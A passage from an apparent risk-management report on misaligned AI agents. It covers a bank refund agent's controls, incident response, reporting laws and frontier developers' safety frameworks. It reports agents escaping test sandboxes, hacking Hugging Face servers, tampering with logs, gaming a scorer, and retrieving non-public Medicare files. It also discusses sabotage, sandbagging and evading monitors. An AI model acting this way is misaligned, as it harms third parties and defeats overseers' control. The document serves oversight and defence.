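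The bank can also make payments easier to reverse by holding each refund for a day before releasing the money. If it stops the agent at the end of the second day, it can cancel that day's refunds and lose only the £40,000 from the first. The hold takes almost no staff time, though it makes every customer wait.

| Measure | Loss from a two-day failure | Expected monthly loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
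| No further measure | £80,000 | £6,400 | None |
| Cap of 200 a day, permanent | £24,000 | £3,600 | About £35,000 a month |
| Cap of 200 a day for three days after each model change | £24,000 | £3,600 | About £1,750 a month |
| One-day hold on every refund | £40,000 | £4,400 | Customers get their money a day later |
| One-day hold, with the temporary cap | £12,000 | £3,000 | Both of the above |

All the figures for caps assume that staff reject every wrong refund they see. The figures for the temporary cap also assume that every faulty update arrives with notice.

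A simple cap also sends the wrong cases to staff. The first 200 refunds of the day go through automatically, even if they are doubtful, while a straightforward claim made after the cap is reached has to wait for staff. CNA reports that, under the final guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The bank could reserve automatic refunds for small claims from customers with no earlier refund. The payment system should check these conditions against the ledger, because an agent trying to close a dispute may describe a doubtful claim as a simple one.

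### Approval by habit

Human approval can make a failure shorter as well as cheaper. During a faulty update, an attentive reviewer would see one wrong refund after another and could raise the alarm within the hour. A reviewer who approves by habit gives neither benefit. Over the two days, the cap sends about 933 wrong refunds to staff, worth £56,000. If they approve a share *a* of these, the total loss is:

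£24,000 + *a* × £56,000

The loss reaches the bank's £50,000 limit when *a* is 46%. If staff approve everything, the loss returns to the full £80,000, and the bank has also paid for the reviews.

The FSB draft tells firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. It also suggests measuring staff by the quality of their decisions and assigning monitoring to people who did not design the system. But a long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness when the agent is usually right. If 0.2% of the refunds it recommends are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error still has an 82% chance of approving 100 in a row. The bank can learn more by adding invented claims with known errors to the queue and blocking payment on them. A reviewer who approves 12 out of 20 such claims is clearly missing errors, and probably needs more time for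 each case or fewer cases.

People can't approve everything an agent does. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the draft's warning that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. For agents, the draft therefore favours "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set the agent's limits and degree of autonomy without approving each decision. It also expects firms to use AI to watch for problems and alert staff. The final guidance still calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA. The bank can follow both approaches if it has its reviewers concentrate on the few decisions that matter most, which are refunds near the limits and decisions made in the days after an update.

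The draft's oversight methods also include a way for people to appeal an AI system's decision. Like complaints, appeals would reveal wrongful refusals but not forbidden payments.

### A means of stopping the agent

*Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (The Star, 2026) reports the draft's warning that agents may depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in. If every refund is wrong, the bank loses about £1,667 an hour. Monitoring saves money only if the agent stops soon after an alarm.

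A stop switch can fail for ordinary reasons. It may block new sessions but still let queued payments go out, or the only person allowed to use it may be away for the weekend. Staff may also hesitate to use it, because switching off the agent leaves more than 3,000 sessions a day unanswered. The bank can test the switch by stopping the agent on a quiet day and timing how long payments continue after the order.

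The hesitation is easier to deal with if the bank has a less drastic option than a complete shutdown. The FSB draft counts a gradual handover from automatic to human operation as a form of "kill switch". The bank could disable the payment tool and let the agent keep answering questions and collecting documents. A manager who isn't yet sure that anything is wrong would be more willing to do that than to close the whole service.

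Someone also needs the authority to give the order. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice with AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and had no clear way to raise concerns when risks appeared. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. For the refund agent, the duty manager should be able to disable payments without first proving what caused the fault.

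### Controls on the supplier's changes

The bank's most expensive failure begins when the supplier changes the model. The most useful protection is a fixed model version, which the bank keeps using until it chooses to switch. The bank can then test the new version before any customer uses it. A version that gets every refund wrong would fail the first test, which would probably prevent the £80,000 failure. A fixed version is better value than any of the caps, provided that the supplier offers one and keeps it unchanged.

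Retesting is less reliable for detecting small increases in the error rate. If a new version gets 0.5% of refunds wrong instead of 0.2%, it has about a 22% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The monthly loss from scattered errors would rise from £2,400 to £6,000, which is above the bank's limit. The bank should therefore move a small share of customers to the new version at first and compare its results with the old version's.

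Fixing the model version doesn't prevent every change. The supplier may still change the hidden instructions or filters around the model, and it will eventually withdraw old versions. The bank also makes changes itself. According to the FSB's final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". So the daily tests have to continue even when the version number stays the same.

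The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes early enough for the bank to act. If a full round of tests takes two weeks, a month's notice leaves time to correct the instructions and test again. According to the FSB draft, some internationally active banks already write a notice requirement into their contracts, check suppliers' release notes for unapproved AI features, and reassess suppliers at regular intervals. Notice doesn't help a bank that has to accept the change anyway, so the bank also needs a fallback and a way to leave the supplier.

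The draft says an exit plan may rely on another supplier or on doing the work manually, but both are harder than they sound. The bank has to test a second model as thoroughly as the first and repeat the tests whenever the policy changes. Handling all 3,333 daily sessions by hand, at six minutes each, would take about 42 people. A more realistic plan is to have staff deal with urgent cases, such as customers in financial hardship, and tell other customers how long they will wait.

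A contractual right to leave has little value if leaving takes nine months, as it would for this bank. The FSB draft recommends making data accessible and portable so that a firm can change supplier with less disruption. The bank should also keep its objective statement, test cases and payment limits outside the supplier's tools, because these take the longest to rebuild and the bank would need them to check a replacement.

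When a supplier won't provide enough information, the draft suggests compensating controls such as extra testing before launch, use only for low-risk work, stricter approval, and warranties or indemnities from the supplier. It calls such controls "sub-optimal" and says a firm may decide not to use the model if these controls can't bring the risk within the firm's risk appetite. In its guidelines, MAS similarly expects firms to consider limiting, suspending or replacing such a service.

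### An aligned model in a misaligned system

A supplier's claim that its model is aligned, even if true, doesn't settle whether the refund agent is. The supplier trained the model towards its own idea of good behaviour across many uses, and Park's experiments showed that commercial models can resist a deployer's legitimate instructions. But a model that follows instructions perfectly may close disputes without staff if the bank tells it to, in which case the misalignment comes from the bank's instruction.

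An agent may also behave well with each part the bank adds, such as the refund policy, the payment tool or the saved notes, but badly with all of them together. In one of the FSB draft's examples, a firm pairs an agent for simple operational tasks with a language model that selects its steps. The tasks have only a few steps, but an error by the model could make the agent repeat them, do them in the wrong order or go beyond its remit. The firm bans the agent from financial transactions until testers have tried to prompt it into exceeding its limits.

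Suppliers' documents are little help with this. According to the draft, system cards may describe how a developer built a model and what it can do without explaining how a financial firm can integrate it safely. The draft also mentions ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which require an outside audit and give assurance about how the supplier is governed. The certificates are useful for choosing between suppliers, but neither they nor system cards show whether the agent will refuse a second goodwill refund.

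Like MAS, the FCA leaves responsibility with the firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA's publication covers AI supplied by a third party or built into another product.

### Insurance and certification

Insurance moves some of the financial loss to another company, but it doesn't correct the customers' accounts or make the agent less likely to fail. Suppose the bank bears the first £25,000 of each loss from the refund agent's wrong payments (the excess), and the insurer pays the rest. After an £80,000 failure, the insurer pays £55,000. If the chance of such a failure is 5% a month, the average payout is £2,750 a month, and the premium would have to be higher to cover the insurer's costs and profit. If the bank adopts the temporary cap, the loss falls to £24,000, which is below the excess, so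 the policy pays nothing. It therefore makes sense to reduce the risk first, then insure only the losses that remain too large to bear. The £240,000 loss from three agents that share a model is a better candidate for insurance.

Whether an existing policy would pay depends on its wording, and the usual types of insurance fit the refund agent's errors badly. Liability insurance generally covers claims by others against the policyholder, but the customers who received too much money have no claim. Crime insurance usually requires someone to have acted dishonestly. Cyber insurance often requires a security breach or a system failure, but the agent had valid permissions and the service was running when it made the payments. A liability policy might cover a claim from a customer who was wrongly refused a refund, unless it excludes losses caused by AI.

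The bank should therefore send the insurer a written list of its own cases and ask which ones the insurer would pay for. The list should include a second goodwill refund, a supplier's faulty update, a false promise to a customer and a wrongly refused claim. The bank should also ask whether 1,333 wrong refunds count as one event or as 1,333, because an excess on each £60 refund would make the cover worthless. Insurers have their own reason to be cautious, because one update can affect every customer of the same model on the same day. An insurer with 100 such policyholders might face 100 claims at once.

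Certification might help an insurer decide what to charge. AIUC-1, the auditing standard in the Eticas comparison, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for AI agents. AIUC therefore has a commercial interest in persuading companies both that agents are risky enough to insure and that certified agents are safe enough to buy. FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists AIUC among the organisations that commented on the draft guidance. AIUC's commercial interest doesn't make the standard wrong, and an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want tests that predict them, but a bank should read the audit report as well as the certificate.

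The bank needs to know which version of the model the auditors tested, with which tools and permissions, and whether they included cases where closing a dispute conflicted with policy. Auditors who tested only the supplier's standard product couldn't have checked for that conflict, because they would not have had the bank's policy.

### When to accept, limit, suspend or refuse

The bank can now compare the remaining risk with its risk appetite. It should count only controls it has tested, and consider harm to customers as well as its own losses.

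- **Accept** the use if the expected loss and the largest plausible single loss are both within appetite for the version now in use.
- **Limit** it if either figure is too high, but narrower permissions, fewer cases or more checking would bring both within appetite.
- **Suspend** it if a running system goes outside those limits, or if the bank can no longer tell whether it has, for instance after a failed test or the loss of its logs.
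- **Refuse** it if no available control brings the risk within appetite, or if one failure could do serious harm that the bank can neither prevent nor put right.

Two cases in the FSB draft show the milder decisions. An insurer wanted a language model to help with claims but could not rule out that it would make things up. The insurer gave only some of its claims staff access to the model, required qualified people to check the output, and sent none of it directly to customers. A large bank postponed a new trading model after tests showed that it did not consistently outperform the existing one and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank kept the old model, which contained no AI.

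The refund agent belongs under "limit". With a one-day hold, its expected loss is £4,400 a month and a two-day failure costs £40,000, so the bank can let it continue at full volume. If the supplier changed the model without notice and the daily tests began to fail, the bank should suspend payments until it knew why, even if no customer had yet received a wrong refund. If a manager proposed letting the same agent close the accounts of customers it flags for suspected fraud, the bank should refuse unless a person decides each case. A customer who loses access to wages and rent money for two days may suffer harm that an apology and £60 will not repair.

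## Responding to an incident and reporting it

The bank has kept the refund agent running, with a one-day hold on every payment. Suppose the supplier changes the model without notice at nine on a Monday morning, and the new version gets every refund wrong. The daily tests fail at nine on Tuesday. By then the agent has handled about 3,333 sessions and granted 667 refunds worth £40,000, and almost all of that money is still on hold. These figures are illustrative, like the bank's others.

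### The order of the response

The bank should first stop or restrict the agent, before anyone knows the cause. The duty manager disables the payment tool and freezes the held refunds, which would otherwise go out one by one during the day. Stopping for an hour delays about 28 refunds if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, the bank sends out about 28 wrong refunds by waiting an hour, and loses the whole £40,000 by waiting a day to confirm the cause.

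OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A bank couldn't apply this rule to every classifier flag, because most are false, but failed tests should be rare enough that it could apply the rule to each one.

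The next step is to preserve the evidence. The bank copies the logs, instructions, policy documents and saved notes as they stood on Monday. It can't copy the model, which runs on the supplier's computers, so it has to ask the supplier to keep that exact version available. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, says in its July 2026 reply to the FSB's consultation that a useful record includes inputs and outputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, the permissions the agent used, human approvals, and the actions that followed. AIUC would not rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not match how the agent reached its decision. The bank should still keep any reasoning it has and treat it as an unverified statement, since it may be the only clue to whether the agent knew the policy.

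The bank then finds everyone affected. It should search from the moment the model changed, rather than from the first complaint, and look for both refunds wrongly granted and refunds wrongly refused. At six minutes each, checking the 667 refunds takes about 67 hours of staff time, and checking the other 2,667 sessions takes about 267 hours. Those other sessions may include valid claims that the agent refused. Customers wrongly refused are worse off than those who received an undeserved £60, so staff should begin with refusals that mention hardship.

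Some of the damage is reversible. The bank can cancel the held refunds, but it then has to decide each claim again, because it owes some of these customers a different amount. If it has already paid any refunds, it should apply the same rule to every customer when deciding whether to ask for the money back. Staff should mark a false reason in a customer's file as wrong but leave the original entry visible, because removing it would destroy evidence.

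To establish the cause, the bank can replay sessions and change one variable at a time. It also has to find out why the fault reached customers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a scheme from the study of human error that separates an unsafe act from the conditions that led to it. Here the act is the wrong refund, and the conditions include a contract that lets the supplier change the model without notice. If the bank only asks for the old version back, the next update could cause the same fault.

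Finally, the bank retests the agent, as it would after any other change, and decides whether to return it to service. For a small repair, AIUC thinks a targeted reassessment is usually enough, provided the bank can show which parts the change did not touch. The risk team should approve the restart rather than the head of customer operations, who has customers waiting and so has a reason to hurry. The agent can restart with the cap of 200 automatic refunds a day, which stays in place until the results look normal.

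### Where a security response falls short

In a security breach, responders look for an intruder, close the way in and cancel stolen credentials. The refund agent acted without an intruder, using its own account and a payment tool the bank had given it, so the logs show no sign of outside access. Changing its password wouldn't help, because the bank would have to give the new one to the same agent. Responders would find the evidence by comparing the payments with the policy, which a security team doesn't normally do.

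The bank still needs the security team to rule out a hidden instruction in a customer's letter before treating the event as misalignment.

### Fields for recording an incident

Firms can learn from each other's incidents only if they record them in comparable ways. AIUC proposed a minimum taxonomy to the FSB for this purpose. Its three main fields are:

- **Source of failure:** where the problem began. It may lie in the model, its data or configuration, a tool, the agent's identity or access rights, or human oversight, or it may come from a third party or from malicious use.
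- **Failure mode:** what went wrong. The choices are an unauthorised action, an erroneous action, misuse, inadequate escalation, and the failure of a control or of the technology.
- **Consequence:** what followed. Apart from financial loss, data exposure and customer harm, a firm can record an interrupted service, a breach of regulation, an effect on the market, or harm that it avoided.

Other fields cover how and when the firm detected the event, which configuration and suppliers it affected, which control limited the loss, and how the firm made and retested the repair.

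The separate fields prevent the confusion of causes with consequences found in many risk taxonomies. For example, the source of the second goodwill refunds would be "configuration", because the closure target was part of the agent's set-up. The failure mode would be "unauthorised action" and the consequence "financial loss". No field has misalignment as a value, so a reader has to infer it when an action was unauthorised or erroneous and the source was not malicious use. Some plain malfunctions would also meet those criteria. The taxonomy also has no field for what information the system had, so the bank should add one.

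*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out the OECD's framework, which has 29 criteria. Its stated purpose is to help policymakers understand incidents across countries and sectors, identify high-risk systems and assess the effects on people and the planet. Countries can use the same format and still respond under their own laws. The framework covers much more than misalignment. The OECD's introduction to it, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, opens with the case of a woman who fell for a fake Brad Pitt, which is an example of misuse by a criminal.

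The two schemes also differ on what counts as an incident. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard. AIUC counts unauthorised actions and serious control failures as incidents even if they harm nobody. An agent that opens a confidential file and does nothing with it has caused an incident under AIUC's definition, but perhaps only a hazard under the OECD's. AIUC's scheme is more useful for a bank's own records because it records which control worked and whether the repair passed its retest. The OECD's format is better for comparing thousands of cases from different industries.

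### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending retrieved non-public files from a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

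OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. That was 83 days after the event and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and they confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the case nine days after the email.

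Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models had taken unintended actions while trying to look up answers.

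The consequences appear to have been small. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. They also said the agent accessed only public information on three other government websites, and was authorised to do so. Information Age adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both accounts may be true, since the attempt failed, but the incident record should still include it.

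### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with reduced safeguards and on systems that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out of those systems and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained access to a customer of the company Modal Labs and to OpenAI's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

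OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI monitor raises an alert |
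| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same board, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity took down a shared internal service. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI then restarted the evaluations. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but by 8 July the agents had set up another. The repairs were sensible for a security fault, but they did not change the agents' behaviour, and the people leading the response did not know what the other team had seen in May. CyberScoop reports that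 OpenAI later concluded the case was as much a failure of alignment as of security. For Hugging Face it was an ordinary break-in by an outside intruder, so the two companies needed to respond differently.

OpenAI and the outside investigators partly disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. On their account, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and then trick it. OpenAI agrees that most agents had the right answer and feared that the scorer would reject it. It adds that its own version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The motive affects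 which fix would work, because hiding the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

OpenAI also blames impossible tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Missing safeguards were another factor. In a later evaluation, giving the model the public ChatGPT's instructions and software in some cases reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but it suggests that the set-up mattered as well as the model.

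METR and Redwood investigated what the agents did and found that about 1,200 had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. But they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident, Mission Local reports. No outsider has tested the account of OpenAI's response in the same depth, so the evidence on "human oversight" comes mostly from OpenAI.

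The table below describes the cases using AIUC's fields and the extra field for knowledge. Several cells need more than one value, and the escalation entries are judgements.

| Field | Refund agent, faulty update | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of failure | Third party | Model, configuration | Model, configuration, human oversight |
| Failure mode | Erroneous action | Unauthorised action, inadequate escalation | Unauthorised action, control failure, inadequate escalation |
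| Consequence | Avoided harm, customer harm from wrong refusals | Data exposure | Data exposure |
| Detection by the operator | Failed test, after 1 day | Review of old runs, up to 54 days later | Security alert, 8 days after the breach began |
| What the system knew | Unknown | Unknown | Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task |

### Which laws require a report

The AI laws with reporting duties mostly bind developers, and they set a high threshold.

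| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident with at least a likely causal link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, with the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
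| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The 2026 amendments left the developers' duty under Article 55 in force. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

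Deployers have a smaller duty under Article 26. A deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A bank that built its own credit-scoring system could be the provider, in which case it would have to report under Article 73 itself. The refund agent is not on the high-risk list, and a wrong £60 payment is not serious harm to property.

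The American laws do not cover the bank, because it has not trained a frontier model. They may not apply to the Hugging Face case either. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

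Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the case arguably fell outside all four. In August an official of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Both judgements came before METR and Redwood published evidence that agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions. This evidence strengthens the argument for deception, but a regulator would still have to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest requirement to meet.

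The Medicare case looks even further from the threshold, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around a restriction on a government website rather than one of OpenAI's own controls. If SB 53 had applied, the 15-day reporting deadline, counted from 12 August, would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI would have reported to California, which would not by itself have informed the victim.

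According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report under SB 53 also requires very little information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to cover the cause, earlier warnings or the people affected. Members of the public can use the same reporting form.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

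For most deployers, an ordinary misalignment incident triggers none of these duties, even if it involves 1,333 wrong refunds. Other laws may still apply, such as those on personal data if the agent disclosed a customer's details, and the bank's supervisor may expect the bank to report a large failure. The bank should also tell the supplier, which may be able to warn other customers using the same model.

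### Near misses

AIUC defines a near miss as an event that could reasonably have become an incident but did not, because somebody intervened in time, a control worked or circumstances happened to prevent it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents themselves. Under either definition, an organisation that records only losses misses the evidence from events that could have caused harm but did not.

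Suppose the payment system's block on second goodwill refunds stops 100 attempts a month. If attempts rise to 180 after an update, the agent has clearly changed, since chance alone would normally move the count by only 10 or so. The loss is zero both before and after the update, so the problem could seem to be over to someone who looked only at losses. The bank can also use the count to work out what it would lose if the block failed. At £60 a refund, that amount would rise from £6,000 to £10,800 a month.

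The events of May and June at OpenAI were already incidents under AIUC's definition, because agents had reached the internet without permission. But no outsider had yet reported any harm, and in such cases staff can easily treat the problem as a technical fault and move on. A shared record might have let the people who handled the outage on 5 July find the observation from May.

Recording every near miss by hand would be too much work. The payment system can count blocked refunds automatically, and staff can investigate when the count jumps or a new kind of attempt appears. The bank should not judge managers by the total, or they will have a reason to stop recording near misses. Those that no control caught deserve the most attention. If a customer phones to return a refund she was not owed, the bank has lost nothing, but it has learned that the agent can make such a payment without any of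 the bank's checks detecting it.

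## How the developers of frontier models classify and manage misalignment

Developers of frontier models assess a model's propensities, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways, and the worst outcomes those tendencies could produce. They do this because no single objective covers all of a model's uses, most of which they never see. A bank can judge its refund agent against one written objective, but other customers use the same underlying model to write software or summarise medical records, and the developer's own staff may use it to help build the next model.

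A small fault matters more to a developer because many companies may use the same model. If 5,000 companies each ran an agent like the bank's on one model, and each agent made 100 forbidden payments of £60 a month, a single tendency to please customers would cost the companies £30 million a month. Yet developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with rarer and worse events, such as a model tampering with its successor's training. The bank can find a wrong refund in its ledger and correct it, but tampering might go undetected until people were already relying on the successor.

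Developers write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in a public document called the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that a model should understand what people want instead of following instructions literally. An agent that met this standard would not treat a closure target as permission to break the refund policy. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

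### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk. Systemic risk comes from these models' most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet this duty. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies. Signing is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer may show compliance in other ways. The Commission began enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

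The chapter lists misalignment as a source of risk. An appendix lists ten propensities, starting with misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. The others include hallucination, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. A bank that used the broad definition would count most of these as misalignment.

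Another appendix names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it may emerge from misalignment, among other things. In the terms of the UK government's risk guidance, misalignment is a cause and loss of control is an event. This avoids the mixture of causes and events found in many taxonomies, but it leaves out misalignment that poses no systemic risk, so the Code would almost certainly not cover the refund agent's payments.

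A signatory must complete the whole assessment before it puts a model on the market. To identify the risks, it lists risks from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, adds the four named risks, and writes scenarios for each. A scenario for loss of control might describe a model that helps with the developer's research and secretly weakens the tests its successor must pass.

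The developer then analyses each risk. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools. The tests must include open-ended exploration, and the developer must reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. The developer also maps how the model could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be, using either a number or a word such as "moderate". Monitoring continues after release, and the developer must give outside researchers free access to the model to support this monitoring.

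Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that missed something, and safeguards that fail. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and start the assessment again.

For the four named risks, the developer must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include propensities. A tier for loss of control could begin where a model can disable its monitoring unnoticed, whether or not it tends to do so. Capabilities are easier to test than propensities, because testers can give the model every reason to show what it can do, while a propensity test covers only the situations they thought of. But if the tiers use capabilities alone, a well-behaved model and a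 badly behaved one with the same abilities would fall into the same tier, and the difference between them would appear only in the rest of the analysis.

The developer sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. In it, the developer must explain how it intends the model to behave, why the risk is acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions serve the same purpose as the review triggers in the bank's risk register. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. The bank may never see any of this, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

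### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has a threshold specifically for misalignment, called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold doesn't require any sign that the system is inclined to do this. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used inside large AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety.

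At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. When the risk is barely plausible, the developer can base this argument on what the models are unable to do. As the models become more capable, the developer will probably also need to restrict their access, monitor their behaviour, and provide evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

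GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In a major change, Anthropic dropped this guarantee in February 2026 and separated what it would do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over competitors and lacks a strong argument that the model is safe, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

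OpenAI has no separate category for misalignment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It treats safeguards against misalignment as a response to capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company but objects that only the cyber category triggers these safeguards. A badly misaligned model could therefore fail to trigger them if its hacking skills were modest.

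In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards during training: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

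*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes OpenAI's new procedures, which require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to outside customers. In the research stage, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. The model's own good behaviour becomes more important as it gains access to real systems. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and checks whether a model's written reasoning reveals enough for monitors to notice misconduct.

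Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, took an exploratory approach to misalignment. The company looked for the point at which a model's reasoning might allow it to undermine human control, but set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, moved misalignment into the same section as machine-learning research. That section has critical levels for research ability and a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). The grouping makes some sense, because a model that does much of a company's AI research also has the best opportunity to sabotage it, though the grouping fits misalignment in a hospital or a bank less well.

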